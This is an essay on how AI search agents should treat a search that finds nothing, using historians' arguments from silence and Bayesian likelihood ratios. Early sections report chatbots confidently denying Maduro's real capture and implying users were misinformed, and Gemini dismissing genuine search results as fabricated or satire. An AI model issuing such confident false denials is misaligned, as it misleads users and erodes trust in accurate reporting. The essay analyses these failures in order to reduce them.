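# How AI search agents should reason when they find no confirmation of a claim

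## What a search that finds nothing tells an agent

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. When people ask an agent to check a claim, it often finds nothing that confirms it. Silence is the absence of any confirming statement in everything the agent has read. Inferring from silence that an event did not happen is called an argument from silence, which historians both use and distrust. The argument is sometimes sound, but it fails when the sources the agent read could not have mentioned the event even if it had happened, or when the agent read very few sources.

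### The Maduro test

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media within hours, and Fortune (2026) reported it the same day. The magazine Wired also asked several chatbots about the capture within hours, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes their answers in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT began its reply with "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, called the premise "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and attributed any sensational claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude, from Anthropic, and Google's system did not make the mistake, according to Gary Marcus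 in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

Confirmation was widely available. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) tracked mainstream news channels on the messaging service Telegram and found that messages about Venezuela jumped abruptly from 3 January, and that the outlets wrote their own texts instead of copying one another. Almost any competent search would have found one of these reports.

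Wired called the denials expected behaviour for systems whose training data ends at a fixed date, and Marcus likewise blamed models that are "stuck in the past". CJR disagrees and concludes that the fault lay in the decision whether to search. When its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Nobody is likely to have retrained the model in two days. Republic World (2026) also tested four chatbots after the capture and found most of them accurate.

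CJR's account explains more than an old training set does, since old training data explains why a model does not know about an event but not why a product with a search tool stays ignorant of it. The retest is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because OpenAI may have changed something between the two tests. Marcus found ChatGPT answering correctly only a couple of hours after he read about the failure, and he suspected a patch. The only testimony from inside a company comes from Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, who told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computation on it. If systems spend less computation on strange-sounding questions, they are least likely to search for the events that most need it.

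The problem had appeared by July 2024. In the hour after President Joe Biden withdrew from the election, the Washington Post asked popular chatbots about it, and almost all of them either denied it or declined to answer. The AI Incident Database preserves the newspaper's report as *Incident 750*. Cases like these are anecdotes, based on a few questions on a single day. Later audits, such as *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), examine the problem more systematically.

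### How a search agent reaches an answer

The first step is deciding whether to search. Live search costs money and slows the reply, so platforms do not run it for every question. An automatic router uses the question's wording and context to determine whether it needs fresh information. As CJR notes, companies do not disclose how their routers work, and a router can wrongly classify a question as answerable from the model's training data.

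If the agent does search, it writes a query, usually a few words from the claim. A search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a URL and perhaps a short extract. The agent opens some of the pages, usually those near the top, and adds their text to the model's context. It then searches again or answers.

Every step of a search discards something, so the agent does not see a page that ranks too low, sits behind a paywall or uses different words from the query. The results also come unevenly from the world's press. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) finds that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do. In one of its examples, the chatbot Grok 3 was asked about an American veteran whom Venezuela had freed, and the first six sources it cited were five US news organisations and an Indian newspaper. This did no harm because the man's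 family had spoken to the US press. If only a newspaper in Caracas had carried the story, the same selection of sources would have contained nothing about it.

### Why recent events look implausible to a model

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. For the version of ChatGPT that Wired used, the cutoff was September 2024, about sixteen months before the raid. The gap is often shorter now. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and July 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But there is always a gap, and it grows for as long as people use the model.

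Ordinary news can be new to a model. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, lists true events from 2025 that were new to some of the models it covered. One is the Myanmar junta's decision in July 2025 to end a four-year state of emergency, which was new to six models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

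A model that doesn't know about an event should be uncertain whether it happened, but it can disbelieve it instead, probably because of how it learns. Training adjusts the model to predict text, and text from before the cutoff repeatedly describes Maduro as president of Venezuela. Sentences that put him in American custody would have been rare in that text, and mostly speculation or rumour. A true report from after the cutoff therefore resembles the false and fictional reports the model was trained on.

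Google's Gemini models supply the clearest cases. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Storyboard18 reports that the model's replies described news articles, images and screenshots as fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the search tool. But search does not entirely remove the disbelief. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro, with search working, who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its written reasoning had described the search results, dated 2026, as "alternate reality or satire". Other questions produced similar reasoning, though the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

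The training cutoff only partly explains why a model doubts the current date. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind studied "date confusion", in which Gemini expresses doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. They measured it with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. Then they fine-tuned one base model, Gemini 3 Flash, several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the example responses. The date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when other companies' models had. Since the base model and its original training data were the same each time, much of the disbelief must be a habit the model picked up from the examples. Such habits can change without newer data, which is fairly good news for anyone building search agents.

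### Four explanations of silence

Suppose a user asks whether a fire killed three workers at a textile factory in a provincial town last Tuesday. The agent runs several searches and finds no page that confirms it. This could happen in four ways.

The claim may be false. Suppose an agent finds no report of a fatal fire said to have happened in a town in a particular week. If the town's daily newspaper reports every fatal fire, and the agent has read all of that week's issues, little else could explain the lack of a report. The agent should conclude that the fire probably did not happen.

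The fire may also have happened without anyone reporting it. Perhaps the town lost its newspaper years ago and the national press seldom sends reporters there. The agent would then have found nothing whether or not there was a fire, so its belief should stay about the same. Further web searches will not help much, but a call to the fire service or the hospital might.

A search may also find no report of the fire because someone suppressed the story. The factory's owner may have threatened the editor, for example, or the police may have ordered news sites to delete it. Here too the agent can infer almost nothing about the fire from the lack of reports, but it should respond differently, by looking where the pressure does not reach, such as in foreign outlets and archived copies of deleted pages. If it finds signs of a ban, it should tell the user, because an order not to mention a fire is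 some evidence that there was one, although authorities suppress false rumours too.

Finally, the search may have missed a report that exists. For example, the town's newspaper may have run the story in the local language while the agent searched only in English. The agent then found nothing because its queries were too narrow, and it should search again before drawing any conclusion about the factory.

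An agent usually cannot tell right away which of these applies, and more than one can, as when only one small outlet carried the story and the search engine ranks that outlet low. It can consider how likely each one is for this kind of event in this place. The replies about Maduro were an extreme case of a missed report, because the press had covered the event everywhere and the systems had searched barely or not at all.

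### Prior probability, likelihood ratio and calibration

An agent can use probability theory to work out how much a search that finds nothing should change its belief in a claim. The prior probability of a claim is how likely it was before the new evidence. An agent can reasonably estimate it from how often claims of the same kind turn out to be true. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the agent's belief, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the evidence counts against the claim.

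Suppose that 40 of 100 claims like the one about the factory fire are true. A thorough search finds confirmation for 90% of the true claims, or 36 of them. For simplicity, suppose also that it never finds confirmation for a false claim. The search then leaves 64 claims unconfirmed, made up of the other 4 true claims and all 60 false ones. Since 4 of those 64 are true, finding no confirmation lowers the probability that a claim is true from 40% to about 6%.

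A poor search finds confirmation for only 10% of the true claims, so it finds nothing for 36 true claims and all 60 false ones. An unconfirmed claim then has a 36 in 96 chance of being true, or 37.5%, only slightly below the 40% chance before the search.

Both searches found nothing, but the thorough one would have been more likely to find something if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.1 for the thorough search and 0.9 for the poor one. Multiplying the prior odds (40 to 60) by this ratio gives the new odds, which match the results from counting. In practice, the ratio depends on how likely it is that someone published a report, that the report stayed available, and that the search reached it.

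For a model that does not search, the ratio is 1, because training data that ends in September 2024 is the same whether or not a capture took place in January 2026. A denial from memory therefore rests on the prior alone. The prior for a foreign army seizing a sitting president is certainly low, but it is well above zero, and the question should have raised it, since people are more likely to ask about such an event when it is in the news.

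How odd a claim sounds to a model is a poor substitute for a prior probability. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to impossible sentences and to merely improbable ones. In one test condition, every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. Earlier work had found that impossible sentences score higher when their words are related to the context. Models newer than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, may do better, but a score that tracks which words usually go together still doesn't estimate how often things happen.

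Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often its statements are true. If a well-calibrated agent gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred statements, about ninety are true. Judging calibration takes many answers, so one wrong denial cannot show that an agent is badly calibrated.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), however, found that giving agents web search made them markedly more overconfident, while a tool for running code, which returns definite results, made them less so. It attributes this to noise in search results. The pattern is not universal. *TimeSeek* (2026) studied forecasting agents and found that search consistently helped in macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology. It also cites other work in which search improved calibration on general questions. The danger for an agent that finds nothing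 is that it becomes more confident just because it searched, regardless of what the search could have found.

### "I found no confirmation", "there is no confirmation", "it did not happen"

These sentences sound alike, and an agent needs different grounds for each.

"I found no confirmation" describes the agent's own search. It is true if the agent searched, read the results and found nothing that confirmed the claim. The agent can support it by listing its queries and the pages it opened.

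"There is no confirmation" is a claim about everything that anyone has published. To assert it, the agent needs grounds for thinking that its search recall was high. Search recall is the probability that the agent's searches would have found a report if one had been published.

"It did not happen" is a claim about the world, so an agent can make it only if the reporting chance is also high. The reporting chance is the probability that an event of this kind, in this place, would have been reported by now if it had happened. After a few English queries about the factory fire, the agent can safely say only "I found no confirmation."

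In its reply about Maduro, Perplexity went from finding no credible reporting of an invasion to denying that one had happened, and then suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation. CJR is too generous when it grants that the reply was technically accurate for describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That date applies only to his being president, and the denial of the invasion is undated. CJR argues more convincingly that a confident error of this kind can persuade people who have read true reports that someone has manipulated them.

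An agent that has not searched should say that it has not checked, because "I found no confirmation" implies that it looked. Anthropic's published instructions to its models come close to this. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at June 2026 and instructs it to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it "can't verify without search". In June 2026, after Claude Opus 5's cutoff, Anthropic suspended access to two other models for about three weeks to comply with US export controls. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the suspension and instructs the model not to deny that it happened.

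This kind of neutrality is appropriate when the agent has had no means of checking a claim. If it has read every issue of the newspaper that would have covered the fire and found no mention of it, "I can neither confirm nor deny it" understates what the agent knows.

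## When historians accept an argument from silence

Historians often have to decide whether something happened when no surviving document mentions it. They have argued for well over a century about when such silence counts as evidence, and most of their rules also apply to an agent reading web pages.

### The conditions

In 1966 the philosopher John Lange collected the conditions that handbooks of historical method had set for the argument from silence. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, lists three. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event. Its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and could not have overlooked this one if it had happened.

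Suppose, in the factory fire example, that the regional fire service publishes a log of all its call-outs, and that the log for last Tuesday does not mention the factory. The log meets Lange's conditions, since the service means it to be complete and would hardly overlook a fire that killed three people. A national newspaper's website does not mention the fire either, but its editors never tried to report every fire in the country. The log has complete coverage, which means that it lists every event relevant to the question, so an event missing from it did not happen. But coverage depends on the question. The same log would not show whether workers had put out a small fire themselves.

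The historians Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier accept a person's silence as presumptive evidence, which stands until something contradicts it, only if that person was in a position to know about the matter and claimed to be giving a complete account. They add that people notice many events but record only those that seem important to them. Lange's wording partly hides this difficulty, because an author can know about an event and leave it out as trivial. An agent therefore has to consider whether a source's author was in a position to know about the matter, meant to give a complete account and would have thought the matter worth recording.

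Few web pages are complete lists, so an agent could rarely use the argument if it always required one. An older rule, published in 1898 by the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, allows the argument in two situations. In the first, the author knew all the facts of a certain kind and set out to record them. The historians' example is the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register that mentions all the provinces of the Empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. In the second, the fact would have been so striking that the author had to mention it. Gregory of Tours, for example, could not have described the lives of the Frankish kings in the sixth century without mentioning regular assemblies of the Frankish people, if there had been any. A long profile of the factory's owner, published a week after the supposed fire, would work the same way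 even though it isn't a list of fires, because a reporter could hardly have left out three deaths.

Langlois and Seignobos were stricter about lost records. They held that a historian can conclude nothing from silence if documents that might have mentioned the fact have disappeared. They rejected the assumption that the lost documents contained nothing interesting, because which documents survive is a matter of chance. An agent faces the same problem when a link in a newspaper's archive is dead.

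Garraghan (1946), in *A guide to historical method*, accepted an argument from silence only if the writer would certainly have known of the fact and would certainly have mentioned it. When both conditions hold, he thought, the argument proves its point "with moral certainty". He expected the historian to show that the writer would have lost something by keeping quiet, such as a reputation for honesty or an advantage over enemies. Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) reproduces the passage.

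Lange thought an argument from silence could never be more than suggestive. His position is closer to Garraghan's than it seems, because Garraghan allows certainty only under two conditions that both include the word "certainly", which moves the doubt to whether those conditions hold. Lange believed that only familiarity with the evidence could settle that, not a general rule. Milstead quotes his reason in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. A historical event may be the only one of its type, so nobody can count how often historians of the time heard about such events, and scholars must rely on hunches. The philosopher Timothy McGrew has since expressed the conditions as probabilities. An agent is sometimes better off than Lange's historian, because some events, such as factory fires, are common enough to count.

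### Marco Polo, Pliny and a monk's rulebook

The historian Frances Wood argued in a book that Marco Polo never went to China, but most historians disagree. Polo doesn't mention the Great Wall, tea or foot-binding, and Wood thought that no outsider could spend fifteen years in the country without noticing them. The Wall is the weakest part of her case, because Polo could easily have overlooked the old earthworks that existed in his day. The Ming dynasty, which came to power in 1368, more than forty years after Polo's death, built most of the brick and stone wall that tourists visit. The omission of tea and foot-binding is harder to explain, because he was well placed to come across both, but he never set out to describe every Chinese custom.

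Pliny the Younger saw the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and later described it in two detailed letters to the historian Tacitus. Wallach (2019) points out in *Inference from absence* that the letters do not mention the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum. Pliny was certainly in a position to know about it, and it was important enough to mention, but he was not trying to give a complete account. Tacitus had asked how Pliny's uncle died, so Pliny told him that, and in the second letter he described his own escape. A detailed account can be incomplete, so an agent that finds a long and vivid eyewitness report of an earthquake should not conclude that a village it doesn't mention was unharmed.

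In 1103 Zongze, a Chinese Buddhist monk, compiled a set of rules for monasteries of the Chan school, known in Japan as Zen. According to *The Origins of Buddhist Monastic Codes in China* (Wu, 2003), a review of a book by the scholar Yifa, the rules became extremely influential at once, and six editions survive. Yet no other source about Zongze mentions that he compiled them, not even the preface that a contemporary wrote for a collection of his writings. These writers almost certainly knew about the rules. Presumably they wanted to honour a teacher and saw no need to list his works, so the condition of completeness failed here too.

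Yifa used the case to answer another argument from silence. Griffith Foulk had argued that the monastic code of Baizhang, an earlier Chan master, was a Song dynasty myth because no earlier source mentions it. If writers passed over Zongze's code, which certainly existed, their silence about Baizhang's is weak evidence that it did not exist. This is a good reply, but it does not show that Baizhang wrote a code, and Yifa concludes only that he could have had one. A single counterexample also does not show how often such omissions happen. To estimate that, a historian would have to take monks known from other evidence to have compiled codes and count how many of their biographers mention it. An agent can do something similar with a newspaper by taking fires it knows about from other sources and checking how many the paper reported.

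### The Talmuds and Cicero

The Jerusalem Talmud and the Babylonian Talmud are both enormous collections of rabbinic law and debate. The editors of each mention the other's community but never mention having its Talmud, and most scholars believe that the two groups worked independently. Louis Jacobs, a scholar of Judaism, found it inconceivable that editors with access to the other Talmud would not have mentioned it. The argument is strong because the editors were collecting rabbis' opinions on points of law, so the other Talmud would have been highly relevant, and they had thousands of occasions to mention it. *Arguments From Silence* (Brooks, 2017) includes the shortness of a text among the reasons why something may be missing from it, but that explanation doesn't apply to either Talmud.

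The conclusion is also modest, because Jacobs infers only that the editors did not have the other Talmud, not that it did not exist. An author's silence is usually better evidence about what the author knew than about what happened.

Classicists similarly infer that Cato the Elder wrote no work on oratory, because Cicero never mentions one. Cato is a major figure in the *Brutus*, Cicero's history of Roman oratory, and Cicero says there that he has read more than 150 of Cato's speeches. He had therefore searched for Cato's writings, and a treatise on the book's own subject would have been worth mentioning. The inference is good but not quite safe, because Quintilian, a teacher of rhetoric in the following century, believed that Cato had written something on the subject. Cicero's silence is therefore probably stronger evidence against a substantial treatise than against a few pages of advice.

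Cicero's silence is much weaker evidence in his speech defending Marcus Caelius, which does not mention that Caelius had been a quaestor, a junior magistrate. Michael Alexander, a historian of Roman trials, thinks Cicero might have left this out for a number of reasons. An advocate selects what will help the client. The same author can be silent in one work because there was nothing to report and in another for tactical reasons, so an agent has to judge the document as well as its author. For example, it should treat silence in a company's annual accounts differently from silence in its press releases.

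### Silence at second hand

Agents often read a summary instead of the source itself, which adds another chance that a fact was left out. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Only fragments of Papias's work survive, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who does not mention Papias referring to either Gospel. As Milstead recounts, the scholar J. B. Lightfoot objected that Cassels was inferring one silence from another, since Papias might have referred to the Gospels without Eusebius reporting it.

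Lightfoot also worked out that Eusebius meant to collect earlier writers' references to books whose place in the Bible Christians disputed, but to record only interesting stories about books that everyone accepted. Eusebius therefore had no reason to report that Papias had quoted the Gospel of John if nobody disputed it, and his silence even suggests that the Gospel's standing was secure. Similarly, writers for fact-checking websites choose claims that people dispute, so an agent that finds no article about a claim there has learned very little about whether it is true.

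Duncan finds the same kind of stacking in "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story about a stolen racehorse. No witness mentions barking, so Holmes infers that the stable dog did not bark, and then that the thief was someone the dog knew. But the dog might have been asleep or drugged, and the witnesses might have been inattentive or lying. Nobody in the story objects, and Duncan concludes that such an argument depends largely on the audience accepting the arguer as an expert. This may be right about how people are persuaded, but expertise should count only when it is knowledge of how a particular source behaves. A language model can produce expert-sounding text about a provincial newspaper without having any information about how its editors choose stories.

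### Why archaeologists trust absence more

Archaeologists routinely infer from absence, and Wallach argues that they are often justified in doing so. In the early 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, a mound that scholars generally identified with Ai, a city the Israelites destroy in the Book of Joshua. She found remains from earlier and later periods but almost none from the Middle and Late Bronze Ages, when the city should have been inhabited, and many scholars concluded that the story was not historical. Thirty years later Joseph Callaway confirmed the result with a larger excavation. He also dug at several other possible sites of Ai, and none of them was inhabited in the relevant period either.

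Wallach gives two reasons why such an inference can be strong. First, people who settle somewhere leave many objects behind. By one estimate, even Stone Age people each made between 10 and 100 stone tools a year, and making each tool left a scatter of flakes. Second, much of this material lasts, especially stone, pottery, metal and bone. A city's inhabitants cannot avoid leaving such traces, whereas a chronicler can choose not to mention the city. The earlier and later remains at Et-Tell also support the inference, because they indicate that the mound preserves such things and that the excavators could recognise them.

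Finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to find something. Wallach assumes that a site where people lived for a generation or more is certain to contain traces, and that a careful excavation has an 80% chance of finding them. If people lived there, the excavators will then find nothing 20% of the time. If nobody did, there may be a 10% chance that a stray object from the period got into the ground, so they will find nothing 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 92, or about 0.22. For a team that only walks over the surface, with a 20% chance of detecting a trace, the ratio is about 0.82. Someone who thought it 50% likely that people had lived there should lower that estimate to about 18% if the excavation finds nothing, but only to 45% if the walk finds nothing. The 80% is illustrative, but the contrast would remain even if that figure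 were off by a good deal.

The history of camels in the southern Levant also raises the problem of what to do with a single find. The Book of Genesis gives Abraham's household camels. William Albright, who usually defended the Bible's accuracy, concluded that this was an anachronism because nobody had found Bronze Age bones or pictures of domesticated camels in the region. In 2013 Lidar Sapir-Hen and Erez Ben-Yosef reported that camel bones appear in substantial quantities in the Araba valley only from the last third of the tenth century BC. They knew of one fragment from an earlier layer but did not change their conclusion because of it.

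Setting this evidence aside is defensible because wild camels had lived in the region and objects do move between layers. Wallach shows that when stray traces are common, finding one trace can be weaker evidence for a hypothesis than finding none is against it. If there is a 50% chance of a stray trace even when the hypothesis is false, and excavators detect 80% of what is there, finding a trace favours the hypothesis by only 2 to 1, while finding none counts against it by 3 to 1.

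One weakness of the camel argument, however, is that Sapir-Hen and Ben-Yosef use a single valley to date the arrival of domesticated camels in the whole southern Levant. Wallach himself insists that inferring a general absence from a local one needs separate support. For example, archaeologists long believed that nobody had reached the Americas before about 13,500 years ago, partly because many sites contained nothing older, but discoveries at other sites have strongly challenged that belief. Absence also means little where people left few durable objects. Archaeologists have surveyed places where written accounts locate the Khoe, nomadic herders of southern Africa, and found none of their sites.

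Historians seldom have anything like the remains of a city, but Wallach thinks an intact archive comes close, particularly one of routine official records. Clerks who register every ship or every death include even the uninteresting ones. For an agent, the nearest equivalents are company registers, court dockets and flight records, provided they are complete for the relevant period.

### Sceptics and defenders

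A ban on all arguments from silence would be too strong a rule for research. It would stop a historian from drawing conclusions from omissions in the *Notitia dignitatum*, and an agent from telling a traveller that a flight missing from an airline's full timetable does not run. The classicist Errietta Bissa states flatly that arguments from silence are not valid. Lange and Duncan agree if this means that they never prove anything by logic alone.

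David Henige's objection is better. For us to know about an event, somebody has to witness it, record it and preserve the record, and then somebody else has to find the record and understand it. Wallach quotes his conclusion that so much evidence has been lost in this process that arguments from its absence are "fatally weak". Elsewhere Henige concedes that historians can sometimes learn about events from such arguments, though they are risky. His objection applies mainly to poorly preserved records and is much weaker when the source is a complete register from last year. But web pages depend on much the same steps, and an agent should be able to say why it expects a report to have got through all of them.

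Brooks, who studies early Chinese texts, defends the argument more boldly than anyone else cited here and calls nonexistence "the correct inference to draw from silence". He reasons that if a thing did not exist, silence is the only trace its nonexistence could leave. But an event nobody recorded leaves the same silence, and nonexistence sometimes leaves other evidence. If the factory was running normally on the Wednesday, a photograph of the undamaged building is far better evidence against a fatal fire than any number of searches that find nothing.

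Brooks is more careful in practice than his principle requires. He lists many reasons a writer might leave something out, including that it was too familiar to mention, embarrassing, or politically dangerous. He adds that modern readers may not recognise a thing under an unfamiliar name. He gives more weight to an absence when it has a clear boundary, for example if an idea appears only in texts written after a certain date, or when something else takes the place of what is missing. The early chapters of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, never appeal to antiquity. This could be an accident because the chapters are short, but in them Confucius argues directly from principle instead.

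### Do important events become known at once?

In the pages that Scriptural Mormonism reproduces, Garraghan warned against trusting silence about the ancient world, where even major news could travel slowly. In the modern age, he wrote, an important event "no sooner happens than it becomes known far and wide". An agent is likely to assume the same, because its model was trained on what people wrote down.

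Garraghan died in 1942, so he wrote this during or before the Second World War, when governments kept a great deal secret. Later events also count against the remark as a general rule. American officials were planning to bomb North Vietnam before the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, but the public learned this only in 1971, when the *New York Times* published the leaked Pentagon Papers. A historian who concluded in 1968 that there had been no such planning, because the press had not reported it, would have been wrong about a major decision.

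The remark is also hard to test fairly, because the important events we can think of are mostly ones that became known. People sometimes recognise importance only much later. Writers at the time of Magna Carta didn't mention its greatness, since they saw it as one feudal document among several. Garraghan was right about public events that have many witnesses and that editors recognise at once as important, such as the capture of Maduro. But a fire that kills three workers in a provincial town may never reach the national press, and an agent that relies on the remark there assumes without evidence that such a fire would probably be reported.

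A well-read person can be unaware of even a widely known event. Garraghan's example is Augustine, who around 405 knew nothing of the Synod of Sardica, a major church council that had met some sixty years earlier. Augustine did know of a rival council that had met at the same time in a neighbouring city, and of the writings of Athanasius and Hilary, which often mention Sardica.

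## Calculating how much a silence should count

Historians use their conditions to decide whether to accept an argument from silence. Most web pages meet those conditions only partly, so an agent also needs to work out how much a particular silence should count. It can do this with probability theory, but it has to estimate the probabilities itself.

### When silence lowers belief

Let T mean that a claim is true, F that it is false, and S that the agent searched and found no confirmation. P(T) is the prior probability of the claim, and P(T | S), the probability of T given S, is how probable the agent should think the claim after the search. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

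P(T | S) = P(T) × P(S | T) / P(S)

P(S), the overall probability of finding nothing, is a weighted average of P(S | T) and P(S | F). If silence is more likely when the claim is false, P(S | T) is below that average, so the fraction P(S | T) / P(S) is less than 1 and the claim becomes less probable. If silence is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the claim's probability stays the same. If silence is more likely when the claim is true, the claim becomes more probable. A prior of 0 or 1 stays the same in all three cases, because no evidence can change it.

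Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives an example where missing evidence should not change the probability of a claim. Smooth snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so it is not evidence either way.

Silence can also support a claim. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) told 325 British participants about a politician who ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had worsened the nation's debt, the silence made participants more inclined to think they had. The effect was stronger when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal. The experiment shows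 how people interpret such a silence, not how often politicians who keep quiet are hiding bad news. But the reasoning is sound, and an agent can apply it when a ministry that knows the facts and would like to deny a killing does not deny it.

How much a silence should lower an agent's belief in a claim depends on d, the probability that the agent would have found a report if the claim were true. This is the reporting chance multiplied by the search recall. If false claims never produce confirming reports, the likelihood ratio for silence is 1 − d. For a claim that starts at 50%, finding nothing lowers its probability to 33% when d is 0.5 and to 1% when d is 0.99. The strength of the evidence against the claim grows without limit as d approaches 1.

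### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false whenever a search is more likely to find something if it exists. Stephens quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, using it in June 2002 about United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The inspectors were presumably more likely to find such weapons if Iraq had them, so their failure was some evidence that it did not. Stephens adds that this does not establish how strong the evidence was, or what anyone should have believed after considering everything else.

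The maxim predates Rumsfeld. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 argument among geologists about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Henry Howorth, who had proposed that Danish pirates brought some of them as anchors, asked where the ridge of debris was that a glacier would have left at its front edge. Thomas Sheppard replied that someone had identified a possible ridge, and that the lack of one would prove nothing anyway. He credited the maxim to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

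Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. Some geologists thought the sea had once covered the land and floating ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell objected that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and that the few reported traces probably had other causes. His two positions were consistent, because a single glacier may leave no ridge, or later events may remove it, but a sea covering a whole country would leave many kinds of trace in many places.

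The philosopher Elliott Sober has explained why the maxim seems true so often. He considered whether two living species share an ancestor. If they do, intermediate creatures once existed. Palaeontologists rarely find fossils of any particular creature, so failing to find an intermediate is only slightly more likely if there was no common ancestor. Wallach works through one case in which there is a 10% chance of finding such a fossil if one exists, and a 10% chance that intermediates existed even without a common ancestor. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers a 50% belief in common ancestry to 48%. Sober remarks that it often seems harmless to say there is no difference when the difference is this small.

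A ratio of 0.91 makes little difference for one search, but ten independent searches with that ratio would lower a probability of 50% to about 28%. An agent shouldn't count ten queries to the same search engine as independent, though, because all ten will miss a page the engine hasn't indexed.

In his model, Sober also assumes that a fossil, once it exists, is equally easy to find whichever hypothesis is true. That doesn't always hold on the web, where a true event may produce dozens of reports and a false rumour only one obscure post, or the other way round.

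### McGrew's three links

Timothy McGrew breaks d down into steps. As Milstead describes the method, a historian asks three questions about an author who does not mention an event:

- If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it?
- If the author noticed it, how probable is it that he recorded it?
- If he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it?

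Multiplying the three answers gives an estimate of d. If each is 0.9, d is about 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, d is 0.30, and the probability stays below 60%. Silence can therefore be weak evidence even when each step is more likely than not.

Extra steps weaken an argument from silence further. Milstead doubles the chain for Cassels's argument about Papias and Eusebius, because each writer had to notice the fact and record it, and each record had to survive. If each of the six links has a probability of 0.95, silence raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 0.6, it rises only to about 51%.

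The product is a minimum for d, because the evidence might also have reached historians by a route that did not involve this author. Such other routes matter more on the web, where many outlets may cover an event. If ten outlets each had an independent 20% chance of carrying a report that the agent would find, the agent would find at least one 89% of the time. But outlets are seldom independent, since they may, for example, all rely on the same news agency.

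### A coup and a killing

A search agent finds confirmation of an event only if five steps all succeed. Someone who can tell others must notice the event, and an outlet must publish a report of it. The report must still be online and in the search engine's index. The agent's searches must retrieve the report, and the agent must recognise that it confirms the claim, which is harder if the report is in another language or spells the village's name differently. A model can also fail at this last step by dismissing a true report as satire.

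Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The product of the first two is the reporting chance, and the product of the last three is the search recall. The illustrative figures below compare a coup in a capital city with the killing of one person in a village cut off from the outside world. Both claims start at a probability of 50%.

| | Coup in a capital | Killing in a cut-off village |
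|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Published | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Still online and indexed | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Retrieved | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Recognised | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Chance of finding a report if the claim is true (d) | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the claim after finding nothing | 12% | 49% |

The agent should now think the coup unlikely, but it has learned almost nothing about the killing.

More searching would not help much with the village. Even if the agent were certain to find any published report, the reporting chance would still be only 0.18, and silence would lower the probability to 45%. Search quality matters more for the coup, which would probably have been reported if it had happened. If the agent ran one badly chosen query with a 30% chance of retrieving a report, d would fall to 0.27 and the probability would drop only to 42%. An agent should therefore find out which link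 is weakest before putting more effort into any of them.

The 50% prior was chosen only for convenience. If 80% of similar claims from that region have turned out to be true, the killing is still 79% likely after a search that finds nothing, and an agent that reported it as probably false would be badly wrong.

### How long the silence has lasted

News takes time to appear, so d depends on when the agent searches. Stephens notes that a statement of absent evidence should include a time period, as in "no bear tracks within the past week". For an agent, the relevant period is the time between the supposed event and the search.

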